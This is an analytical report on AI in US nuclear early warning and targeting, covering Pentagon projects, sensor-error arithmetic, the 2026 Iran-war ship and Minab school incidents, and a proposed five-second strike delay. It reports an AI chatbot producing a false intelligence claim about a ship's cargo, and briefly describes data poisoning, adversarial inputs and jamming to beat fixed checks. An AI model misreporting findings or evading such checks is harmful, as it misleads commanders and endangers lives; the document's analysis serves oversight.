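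In a second project, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in September 2026 for software to merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Under its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert and record where the data came from. It could send alerts to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process, so the Pentagon can decide later how much human confirmation to keep.

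Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in missile defense, where crews with few interceptors must quickly choose which missiles to shoot at. Speed is easier to justify there because firing an interceptor at nothing is only an expensive mistake. But SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that American early-warning satellites serve both missile defense and nuclear warning. Software bought for missile defense could therefore easily end up influencing nuclear warning.

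Strategic Command has mostly talked about planning. General Anthony Cotton, then its head, said in October 2024 that it was developing AI tools to support leaders' decisions. He later said that if a president asked how to carry out some action, he would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted help processing intelligence and tracking the status of his forces. In March 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles suggested that AI could pick the fastest and safest route for a launch order. Trevithick (2025) collects these statements in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*.

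Thirty specialists met in Washington in February 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a broad understanding among them that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing. The apparent conflict with Shanahan, who saw no sign of such plans that September, probably comes from different definitions of AI. The specialists counted "classic AI", which follows rules that programmers write and helps merge data from several command centers. Software that learns its own rules from data is newer and more contested.

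| Project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based fusion software | Merges early-warning data from several command centers | In use by February 2025 |
| False-track software | Removes false missile tracks from satellite data | Due in service in 2025, apparently without public confirmation since |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Merges satellite, radar, video and intelligence data | Bids due September 24, 2026 |
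| New missile-tracking sensors | Tell real missiles from decoys | Bids sought in February 2026, with a demonstration in orbit planned within two years |
| Strategic Command's decision tools | Help staff prepare options and process intelligence | In development in October 2024 |
| AI routing of launch orders | Finds the fastest and most secure path | An idea that Neuman raised in March 2025 |

The defense analysts Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work on protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack continues. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought much of NC3 was too old to run modern AI, and saw this as a chance to set rules before newer equipment arrives. They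 knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add AI or comparing them with other ways of giving a president more time.

### Who gets the minutes

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. Agahi also suggests using it to check for faulty equipment. Such checks might have caught the chip failure of June 1980 sooner, although officers recognized the resulting warning as false within minutes anyway.

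AI can't save much time in the first minutes of a warning. In Marsh's timings, the longest step before the president's decision was the wait for a second type of sensor. Software can't shorten that wait, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Even by the Union of Concerned Scientists' longer estimate for assessment, AI might save two or three minutes at best.

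Faster sorting could still make a difference if the deadline stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that crews take four minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and leaders have twelve minutes to decide. Under the exponential assumption in Barrett and colleagues' model, e^(−12/4), or 5%, of false alarms are unresolved at the deadline. If software cuts the average to three minutes, the share falls to e^(−12/3), or 1.8%. But if leaders get used to quick answers and start deciding within nine minutes, the share returns to e^(−9/3), or 5%. They would then be worse off than before the software, because the radar would take just as long to detect a missile and more of its evidence would arrive after the earlier deadline.

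Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up the whole conflict. Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI center, judged in 2025 that the danger of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweighs AI's benefits for stability. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the most consequential risks may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe, more than from giving it authority over weapons. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Faster analysis will give a president more time to think only if someone decides to reserve the saved minutes for that purpose.

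Cotton's example of answering the president in minutes is also about planning, where hours may be available. AI therefore seems likely to save the most time on decisions that were not especially rushed, and the least in the few minutes after a launch.

A rival's reaction to AI can also reduce the time available for a decision. If AI helps one country find another's mobile missiles and submarines, the second country has a reason to fire its missiles sooner. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly safe from this in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. India and Pakistan are also neighbors, so their missiles take less time to arrive. A country may also assume the worst about a rival's software, such as that its warning system can launch missiles automatically, and prepare to strike first. An American program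 that gives Washington an extra minute could therefore leave leaders elsewhere with several fewer minutes to decide.

The importance of a lost minute depends on how a country keeps its nuclear weapons. SIPRI considers the danger greatest for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, so a mistaken assessment there would take longer to lead to a launch.

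On balance the pessimists have the better argument about the first few minutes, mainly because no known rule reserves the time AI saves for checking. Such a rule would not be hard to write. After the 1980 alarms, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before sending crews to their aircraft. Planners could require a similar check with AI by keeping the old deadline and using the saved minutes to verify the warning. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates similarly asked that leaders get more time to judge whether their information is reliable, citing the fallibility of AI.

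### How much one alarm proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows what kind of check would be worth the time. Suppose one alert in a million is a real attack, and a warning system raises the alarm for 99% of attacks and 0.1% of other alerts. Out of a million alerts, it will almost certainly flag the one attack, along with about 1,000 false alarms. Each alarm therefore has only about a 0.1% chance of being real, even though the system is wrong about only one alert in a thousand.

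A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would rule out all but about one of the 1,000 false alarms and nearly always confirm the real attack. When both sensors report an attack, there is about a 50% chance that it is real.

The result is very different if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the same software cleans up the data for both. About 500 false alarms then survive, and agreement between the two means only about a 0.2% chance of an attack. In general, if q is the share of false alarms that the second check repeats, the odds of an attack after both alarms are

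(1/1,000,000) × (0.99/0.001) × (0.99/q).

The last column below repeats the calculation for a crisis in which one alert in a thousand is real.

| Share of false alarms that the second check repeats | Chance of attack if both agree, one alert in a million real | Chance of attack if both agree, one alert in a thousand real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
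| 50% | 0.2% | 66% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

In calm times, most of the value of a second sensor's agreement is lost between the first row and the second. Two sensors that share one false alarm in a hundred would look independent in most tests, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack than an officer believed. A check that repeats half the errors still has some use, because an alarm it contradicts is almost certainly false, but it lets through 500 times as many false alarms as an independent check.

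The starting figure of one in a million is, if anything, too high for peacetime. At 6,500 alerts a month, it implies a nuclear attack about every 13 years, and the United States has used satellites to watch for missiles for much longer than that without detecting an attack. The false-alarm rate would produce about 78 alarms a year, which happens to fall within the range of yearly totals for minor NORAD conferences between 1977 and 1983.

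### Evidence the software has not filtered

Like the officers of 1979 and 1980, anyone confirming an AI system's alarm needs at least one source of evidence that has not passed through the model, such as a plain radar display or a phone call to the crew at the radar site. SIPRI also suggests training and backup arrangements that let operators cross-check information from several sources and systems.

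The Defense Innovation Unit asks for a record of where data came from and for "transparent reasoning". These would help an officer see whether an alert is based on one sensor or several. But they don't provide an independent check, because the software that issued a mistaken alert would also produce the explanation for it.

Merged displays can lead officers to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data and shows a 50% chance of attack. An officer who thinks the score comes from the satellite alone then sees the radar track and counts it as new confirmation. Counting the radar twice raises the officer's estimate from 50% to 99.9%. A display could prevent this by listing the sensors already included in the score.

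The wording of an alert also matters. Jon Wolfsthal, who runs the global risk program at the Federation of American Scientists, compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one stating that the software has detected launch preparations, although both could describe the same satellite image.

Keeping a person in the loop protects against corrupted data only if that person has other data to compare with an AI system's output. Neuman said a person must stay in the loop because, if someone corrupted the data going into the system, there would be no way to tell whether the output was right. But a person who sees only that output couldn't tell either.

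If officers spend a three-minute pause looking at a confidence score, they will probably end up trusting it about as much as they did at the start. They need to spend the pause on checks that could produce evidence against the alarm. One officer could write down where and when a radar should detect the missile if the alert is right, and then watch for it. Another could call the satellite ground station to ask whether the sensor is behaving normally, while a third looks for notices of a planned launch.

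The workshop's background papers argue that modern missiles are unlikely to leave enough time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. That seems right if verifying means retracing the model's reasoning. Checking one of its predictions against radar is much quicker, and crews already wait for the radar. Even the radar check may take too long for a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, and extra software would not change this.

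Software that filters out false tracks needs a check for missed missiles rather than false alarms. If the filter discarded a real missile, radar would eventually pick it up, but the crew would have lost several minutes. Reviewing a sample of the discarded tracks each day would show how often the filter makes this mistake. It would also give crews practice, which they will need if the software cuts the number of false alarms they handle by four-fifths and then one day fails.

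### No real attack to learn from

Nobody knows the error rates for the most important events, although all of this assumes that somebody does. There has never been a nuclear missile attack on a country with a warning system, so engineers can't measure what share of attacks their software would detect. They can train and test it on missile tests, space launches and the conventional missiles of recent wars, but these rockets usually fly alone or in small groups, and nobody is blinding the satellites at the same time. AI systems often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, and conditions in a nuclear war would be very different.

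The usual remedy for the lack of real attack data is to train on simulated attacks. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate or use such synthetic data in a bidder's favor. Simulations are useful for testing whether software can handle thousands of objects at once or a failed sensor. But a simulation contains only the attacks its designers thought of. A model trained on it would rate a warning by how closely it matched the designers' idea of an attack, much as Petrov judged the 1983 warning against his own, and could miss an attack that began differently.

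SIPRI wrote in 2025 that AI was good at predicting where a missile will land, which depends on physics, but much less good at predicting what a government intends. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, but predictions of intent are limited more by missing data than by the models' skill. No model has a record of predicting nuclear attacks that anyone could check, so a high confidence score on such a question mostly reflects the assumptions that went into the training.

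### When someone wants the alarm to be wrong

The arithmetic above also covers only accidental errors. Two sensors that work on different physical principles rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker who knows that officers compare them can try to deceive both. Attackers can also slip altered examples into a model's training data (data poisoning), or make small changes to an input that a person wouldn't notice but that would cause the model to misread it.

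An attacker would probably rather hide a real attack than fake one. A country has little to gain from convincing Washington that it has just launched missiles, though a third party might want to start a war between two others. An attacker who learned how the false-track filter works could try to make real missiles look like false tracks. The new sensors the Pentagon sought in February 2026 are partly meant for the reverse problem, telling decoys from missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. A fixed pause could also help an attacker who knows its length, because they would only have to jam the radar or tie up the phone lines until it ended. If the check produces no answer, officers should treat that as missing evidence, since a jammed radar can't show whether the sky is empty.

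It may be easiest to deceive people before any alarm sounds. Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that countries are experimenting with deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns meant to affect government decisions. Shanahan gives the example of fake video of a leader's statement during a crisis. Such deception doesn't require tampering with a satellite. In the calculation above, a false intelligence assessment that raises the expected share of alerts that are real attacks from one in a million to one in a thousand changes the odds as much as a false radar track would, and a single mistaken alarm would then look like an even chance of war.

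An unintentional error in an intelligence system would have the same effect. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Officers could then at least ask whether their reasons for expecting an attack came from a model, and whether anyone had checked those reasons before the alarm.

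## Two AI-related intelligence failures in the 2026 Iran war

In 2025 Shanahan worried that AI errors in ordinary intelligence work could reach commanders unnoticed. This happened during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with AI. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a school that an outdated database listed as a military site, though people dispute AI's role. In both cases officers had much more time to check the intelligence than a missile-warning crew would.

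### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

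Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN passages in which two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding.

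One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is probably an overstatement. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicts a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a more likely result of boarding a cargo ship. Still, a boarding party might have opened fire, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

CNN named neither the ship nor the chatbot, and could not find out what the cargo really was. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) points out the most important gap, which is that nobody has publicly explained how the error was discovered. If officials found it in a review that every boarding requires, the same review would probably catch the next one, but if an officer just happened to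 ask where the claim about the cargo came from, the military was lucky. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

### Why so many readers missed it

The analyst failed to check the chatbot's answer, and other people read the report and acted on it. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Readers of a standard report tend to assume that its writer compared the sources and that somebody reviewed the result. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone did this work.

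Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming expert and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain the uncertainty in their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias.

An example with invented numbers shows how much format could matter. Suppose five officers read the claim one after another, and each has a 30% chance of questioning it as a pasted chatbot answer but only a 3% chance as a standard report. The chance that nobody questions it is 0.7^5, or 17%, for the chatbot answer and 0.97^5, or 86%, for the report. Five more readers would only lower the second figure to 74%, so one reader who opens the manifest is more useful than several who approve the report. In practice, the chance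 that nobody questions the report could be even higher, because later readers may assume that earlier ones have checked it.

In 1980, the error from a faulty chip also reached officers in a trusted format, but they could check the sensors directly. Readers of the ship report needed a similar way to check the manifest and the intercepts. If the report had cited the exact evidence for its claim about the cargo, any reader with access to that evidence could have checked the claim, perhaps in minutes.

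A label disclosing the use of AI, which Shanahan wants for assessments that support nuclear planning, would also have helped. But readers will probably start to ignore such labels once most reports carry them. The Pentagon's principles already require AI systems to be traceable, but Schuler writes that organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give AI models to all three million of the department's personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Many more people will then be able to produce a convincing report about a subject they don't know well.

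### How long a boarding can wait

Planning the interception, preparing an armed team and getting aircraft into the air must have taken hours at least. The ship was also easy to follow, and the decision could wait until it reached a port or other waters where American forces would not board it. A cargo ship traveling at 14 knots, for example, needs more than 14 hours to cover 200 nautical miles. In that time a second analyst could read the manifest, look up the shipper and ask a specialist whether the listed parts have a nuclear use, whereas a missile-warning crew has only minutes for its checks.

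Waiting would have done little harm even if the report had been true, since nuclear components pose no immediate danger at sea. Officers could also check the report while they prepared to act. The aircraft and the boarding team could turn back until the last moment, like the bombers that took off on warning and waited for orders.

The check should therefore have started when commanders began planning, or before the report circulated. Officials left it until just before the operation, which put them under needless time pressure. It is also harder to raise doubts at that stage, because the officer has to stop an operation that colleagues have spent hours preparing. A better rule would assign a second analyst to the original evidence as soon as planning starts, and forbid the boarding until that analyst has reported. Boarding the ship would also have revealed its cargo, but the check was meant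 to prevent that step.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Military Times, citing CNN's sources, reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had worked out the target's coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that predated the school.

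An American analyst studying possible targets had noticed years earlier that the site had changed and had recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to choose targets, so the information never reached commanders. These details come from *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting for the Russian state outlet Vesti.

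Extra time could have saved the school only if the officer had used it to check evidence outside the database, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note. An officer who spent another hour studying the same database would have seen the same wrong entry.

### What part Maven played

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, software that searches satellite images, drone video, social media and other data for people and objects of interest. It includes Anthropic's Claude model, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Nobody has established publicly whether Maven recommended the school as a target or what it showed the people who approved the strike.

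In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as factors. The headline of Erfan's summary goes further than those officials did, saying simply that the Pentagon blamed AI.

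The two accounts can be reconciled. People left the wrong entry in the database, and a human planner working slowly might have used it too. But software that lets a military hit 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, makes it harder to examine each target. If one entry in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such entry. Striking the same list over three weeks would give planners more time to look for any outdated entries, though it would not change the chance that the list contained one.

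Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Humans could have approved the strike without anyone verifying the target. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

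### The time before the first strike

Because the United States and Israel started the war, planners had whatever time preceded the attack to recheck fixed targets such as the school, and the people maintaining the database had years. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 fixed targets would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week. Some targets could not have been rechecked this way, because Maven was still generating coordinates after the war began and a mobile launcher may drive away within the hour. But a strike on a building that has been on file for years can be delayed until analysts have a new photograph.

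The military also needed people to do the checking. The Decoder reports that Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Together with the staff cuts Bloomberg reported, this suggests that requiring an extra hour per target might have produced a backlog, and then pressure to skip the check.

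The false alarm of November 1979 makes a useful comparison because officers had so little time and still caught the error.

| Incident | Time for checking | Who could have used it | Check that was missing | Check that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Minutes | Officers at the command posts | A barrier between test software and live screens | Comparison with data straight from the sensors |
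| Chinese ship, 2026 | Probably hours | The analyst, reviewers and the officers planning the boarding | A look at the original evidence before the report circulated | A late look into the report, for reasons still unknown |
| Minab school, 2026 | Years for the database, and the planning period before the war | Database staff and Central Command's planners | A link from the analyst's note to the database, and a recent image of the site | None in time |

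Somebody had to look for independent evidence in 2026, whereas the officers in 1979 already had it in front of them. An officer in a hurry is unlikely to look for such evidence unless a rule requires it.

### Asking the software to look again

After Minab, Palantir, which makes Maven, upgraded the system to re-review its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites Bloomberg. This confirmation step in software could catch an entry that is very old or that conflicts with a newer image elsewhere in the system.

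However, the re-review can only use data that Maven can reach. If the analyst's note was still in an unconnected tool, Maven could review the entry repeatedly without finding it. The second review might also repeat the mistakes of the first, because the same software would be judging much of the same data. A stricter design would give each building's entry on the target list an expiry date. After that date, the software would withhold the coordinates until a person had examined a recent image and recorded how the building was being used. Commanders in a hurry could still override the block, but they would have to do so openly, and investigators could later see who had done it.

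### What investigators have released

The military opened an investigation into the Minab strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

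Bloomberg found that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the administration had still not admitted it by mid-October, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. The Pentagon had apparently not released the report by early December. The government has also yet to say whether a human verified that the target was accurate, a question that Military Times calls central to the inquiries. There seems to be no public inquiry into the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, so almost everything known about it comes from CNN's four sources.

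## The proposed five-second minimum and experiments on added time

In both failures of the Iran war, officers had hours or longer to check the intelligence, and for most of that time nobody checked it. The same year, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the strike.

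### What the rule would cover

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, begins with an imagined naval officer in the South China Sea. A targeting system reports with 94% confidence that a fast attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier, and it lets her authorize a strike instantly. She can read the score but has no time to ask whether the radio signal the system matched to the boat really came from it. She approves the strike. The Pentagon's autonomy directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ARI objects that an approval like hers would satisfy it.

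The five-second minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which react within milliseconds to protect armored vehicles from rockets and missiles. Operational commanders could waive the minimum, and the services could require longer waits where many civilians are nearby, the target is ambiguous or a mistake would be hard to reverse.

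A five-second delay matters little against some targets and a lot against others. A boat doing 40 knots covers about 100 meters in that time, while a subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 1.5 kilometers. ARI accepts that the rule would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that fires at machine speed, but argues that American forces already face delays, because data arrives late and air-defense systems such as Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. ARI puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", so some may be shorter than five seconds. Systems with shorter windows would have to slow down or get a waiver.

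The exclusions and waivers remove most of the cases in which seconds matter. ARI calls the remaining decisions "non-time-critical", and five seconds is very little time for them. If a single officer had approved all of the roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war, a five-second wait for each would have added about 83 minutes. That would not have slowed the campaign noticeably, and nobody could have discovered in five seconds that the database entry for the Minab school was out of date.

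ARI responds that the rule sets a minimum, which commanders can lengthen. That minimum would do some good, because it would forbid instant approval and systems that pass a recommendation straight to a weapon. But a minimum can also become the normal practice, especially when commanders want more strikes, and the same commanders could waive the rule.

### Where the number comes from

ARI defends the five-second minimum by citing research for a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers who resume control of an automated car. Drivers need roughly three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, meaning how soldiers tell friend from enemy. Soldiers became significantly worse at this when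 position updates on their displays arrived about ten seconds late.

Neither body of research tests the situation the rule covers. A driver who looks up sees the road independently of the car's software, whereas the naval officer sees the software's assessment. The driver also takes over in response to an alert from the car, while the officer would have to overrule a system that reports high confidence. ARI calls driving a close civilian analog and notes that there is little research on the military case.

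The combat identification result concerns old data, not slow decisions. An officer who waits ten seconds in front of a live display ends up with newer information. The study is a good reason to keep the display updating during a pause, but it provides little evidence about how long the pause should be, so five seconds is best treated as a reasonable guess.

### The Tornado shot down in 2003

ARI's own example is a hard case for the proposal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. ARI writes that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and that the operator, although nominally in control, was in effect a witness. It concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have helped, and claims only that a minimum wait would leave room for a solution.

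The interceptor's flight took up some of those ten seconds, so the operator may have had less than five in which to stop the launch. In that case the rule would have added a little time, but it is doubtful that it would have applied. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. ARI would exempt systems engaging inbound munitions, so this error could also have exempted the Patriot from the rule. Congress could avoid this by basing the exemption on the weapon. Trophy can only hit projectiles close to a vehicle and could be exempt, while a Patriot, which can shoot down both missiles and aircraft, would have to qualify in some other way.

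The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. This is the best argument for a pause in the Tornado case, and it depends on new radar data rather than on the operator thinking harder. The right length for the pause would be the time the system needs to reclassify a turning aircraft, which an engineer could measure. The crew had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Without different training, an operator might well have spent an extra five seconds waiting to be allowed to fire.

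### Waiting, and deciding before seeing the advice

Better experimental evidence comes from a much less dangerous task. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI offered advice, and the researchers made it misidentify the key ingredient a quarter of the time. They recruited 260 American adults online and analyzed data from 199. Most of those excluded had kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

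Each participant saw two of the six versions of the task, picked at random. One version had no AI. Two others showed the AI's advice at once with an explanation, and one of these also gave a confidence score. The remaining three used cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". The first of the three showed a message that the AI was processing the image and made people wait 30 seconds for its advice. The second required people to give their own answer before seeing the advice, then let them change it. The third showed the advice only if they clicked a button.

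| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | Effect size of forcing (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% | 0.03 |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% | 0.66 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% | 0.37 |

The last column compares forcing with advice shown at once, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Forcing clearly helped people resist bad advice, but it undid less than half of the harm from that advice, and people with no AI still did much better on those questions.

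Forcing barely changed accuracy over all the questions, so it presumably lowered accuracy when the advice was right. The table implies that people who saw correct advice at once found the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% with forcing. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it matters if an AI is usually right. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, forcing would stop people from following 16 of the 100 wrong ones, but would lose about 500 correct answers among the other 9,900. A commander would accept that trade only if a mistaken strike were at least 30 times as bad as a missed one. That is probably true when the target might be a school, but probably not when it is a missile about to hit a ship.

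### A bare pause and a pause with a task

The 30-second wait is close to a bare pause, since nobody told people what to do with it, while answering first gives them a task. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, which could mean that a bare pause works as well as one with a task. However, the analysis covers 663 answers to wrong advice spread over five designs, or about 130 for each, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

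The wait also came before the advice. The researchers expected people to form their own answer while they waited and then compare it with the AI's. ARI's five seconds would come after the officer has seen the recommendation. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes two reasons this matters. Advice acts as an anchor, keeping a person's later judgment closer to it, and people tend to treat whatever is in front of them as all there is to know. The meal experiment is therefore evidence for withholding a recommendation for a while, but only weak evidence for delaying the strike after showing it.

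Having officers record their own answer before seeing the software's seems the better design for a warning center, though there is no proof that it works better than waiting. It leaves a record of the officer's initial judgment, and an officer cannot complete it just by watching a countdown. Participants in the experiment had the photograph to judge, and an officer would similarly need the radar track or the original image. Without such evidence, the officer's first answer would be a guess, and there would be little reason to prefer it to the software's.

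People may resist these designs. Participants rated forcing as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. The more they trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between displays. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much friction can add to mental load and reduce performance. It also credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the designs Buçinca and colleagues reported required that. Such a requirement would be useful to test on officers, because it resembles the search for contrary evidence that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

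All these participants were online workers paid $2.50 to choose food, with a small bonus for the best performers. Officers have training and much stronger reasons to be careful, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer. The direction of the effect probably carries over to officers better than its size does.

### Time limits set by physics and by policy

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person may have too little time to check a machine. The shortage is inherent when the situation imposes it, as when a missile is in flight, and induced when superiors expect people to keep up with the machine. The distinction is helpful because someone in charge can allow more time in the second case.

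Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of AI to list targets in Gaza, which the magazine +972 reported from anonymous military sources. Automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Officers complained that they worked as if in a factory and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, just to make sure the target was male.

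Twenty seconds is four times ARI's minimum, so if the account is accurate, these officers would have complied with the five-second rule on every strike while checking almost nothing. A longer pause would not have helped either, given their incentives. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the machine and is wrong takes the blame, while one who accepts its recommendation can blame the machine. Petrov's reprimand in 1983 suggests that even being right may not protect the officer. Commanders who want officers to use the time for checking would have to stop counting approvals, and perhaps start counting the errors that reviewers catch.

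*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning given at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. For fixed targets, the speed is mostly a choice about how many to strike in a day, though the warning's wording makes it sound like a property of the technology.

Amoroso and colleagues class the shortage of time in nuclear warning as inherent scarcity. They doubt that AI would ease it, because checking each alarm may take as long as the software saved. But a missile's flight time is a deadline only for a country that plans to fire before the warheads land, so the scarcity is partly inherent and partly a result of that plan.

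| Decision | What limits the time | Who could allow more |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket aimed at a tank | The rocket's flight | Nobody |
| Firing silo missiles before warheads land | The missile's flight, and the plan to fire first | The president, by relying on weapons that would survive |
| Boarding the Chinese cargo ship | The commanders' schedule | The commanders |
| Approving a listed target in Gaza | Demand for more targets | The commanders |

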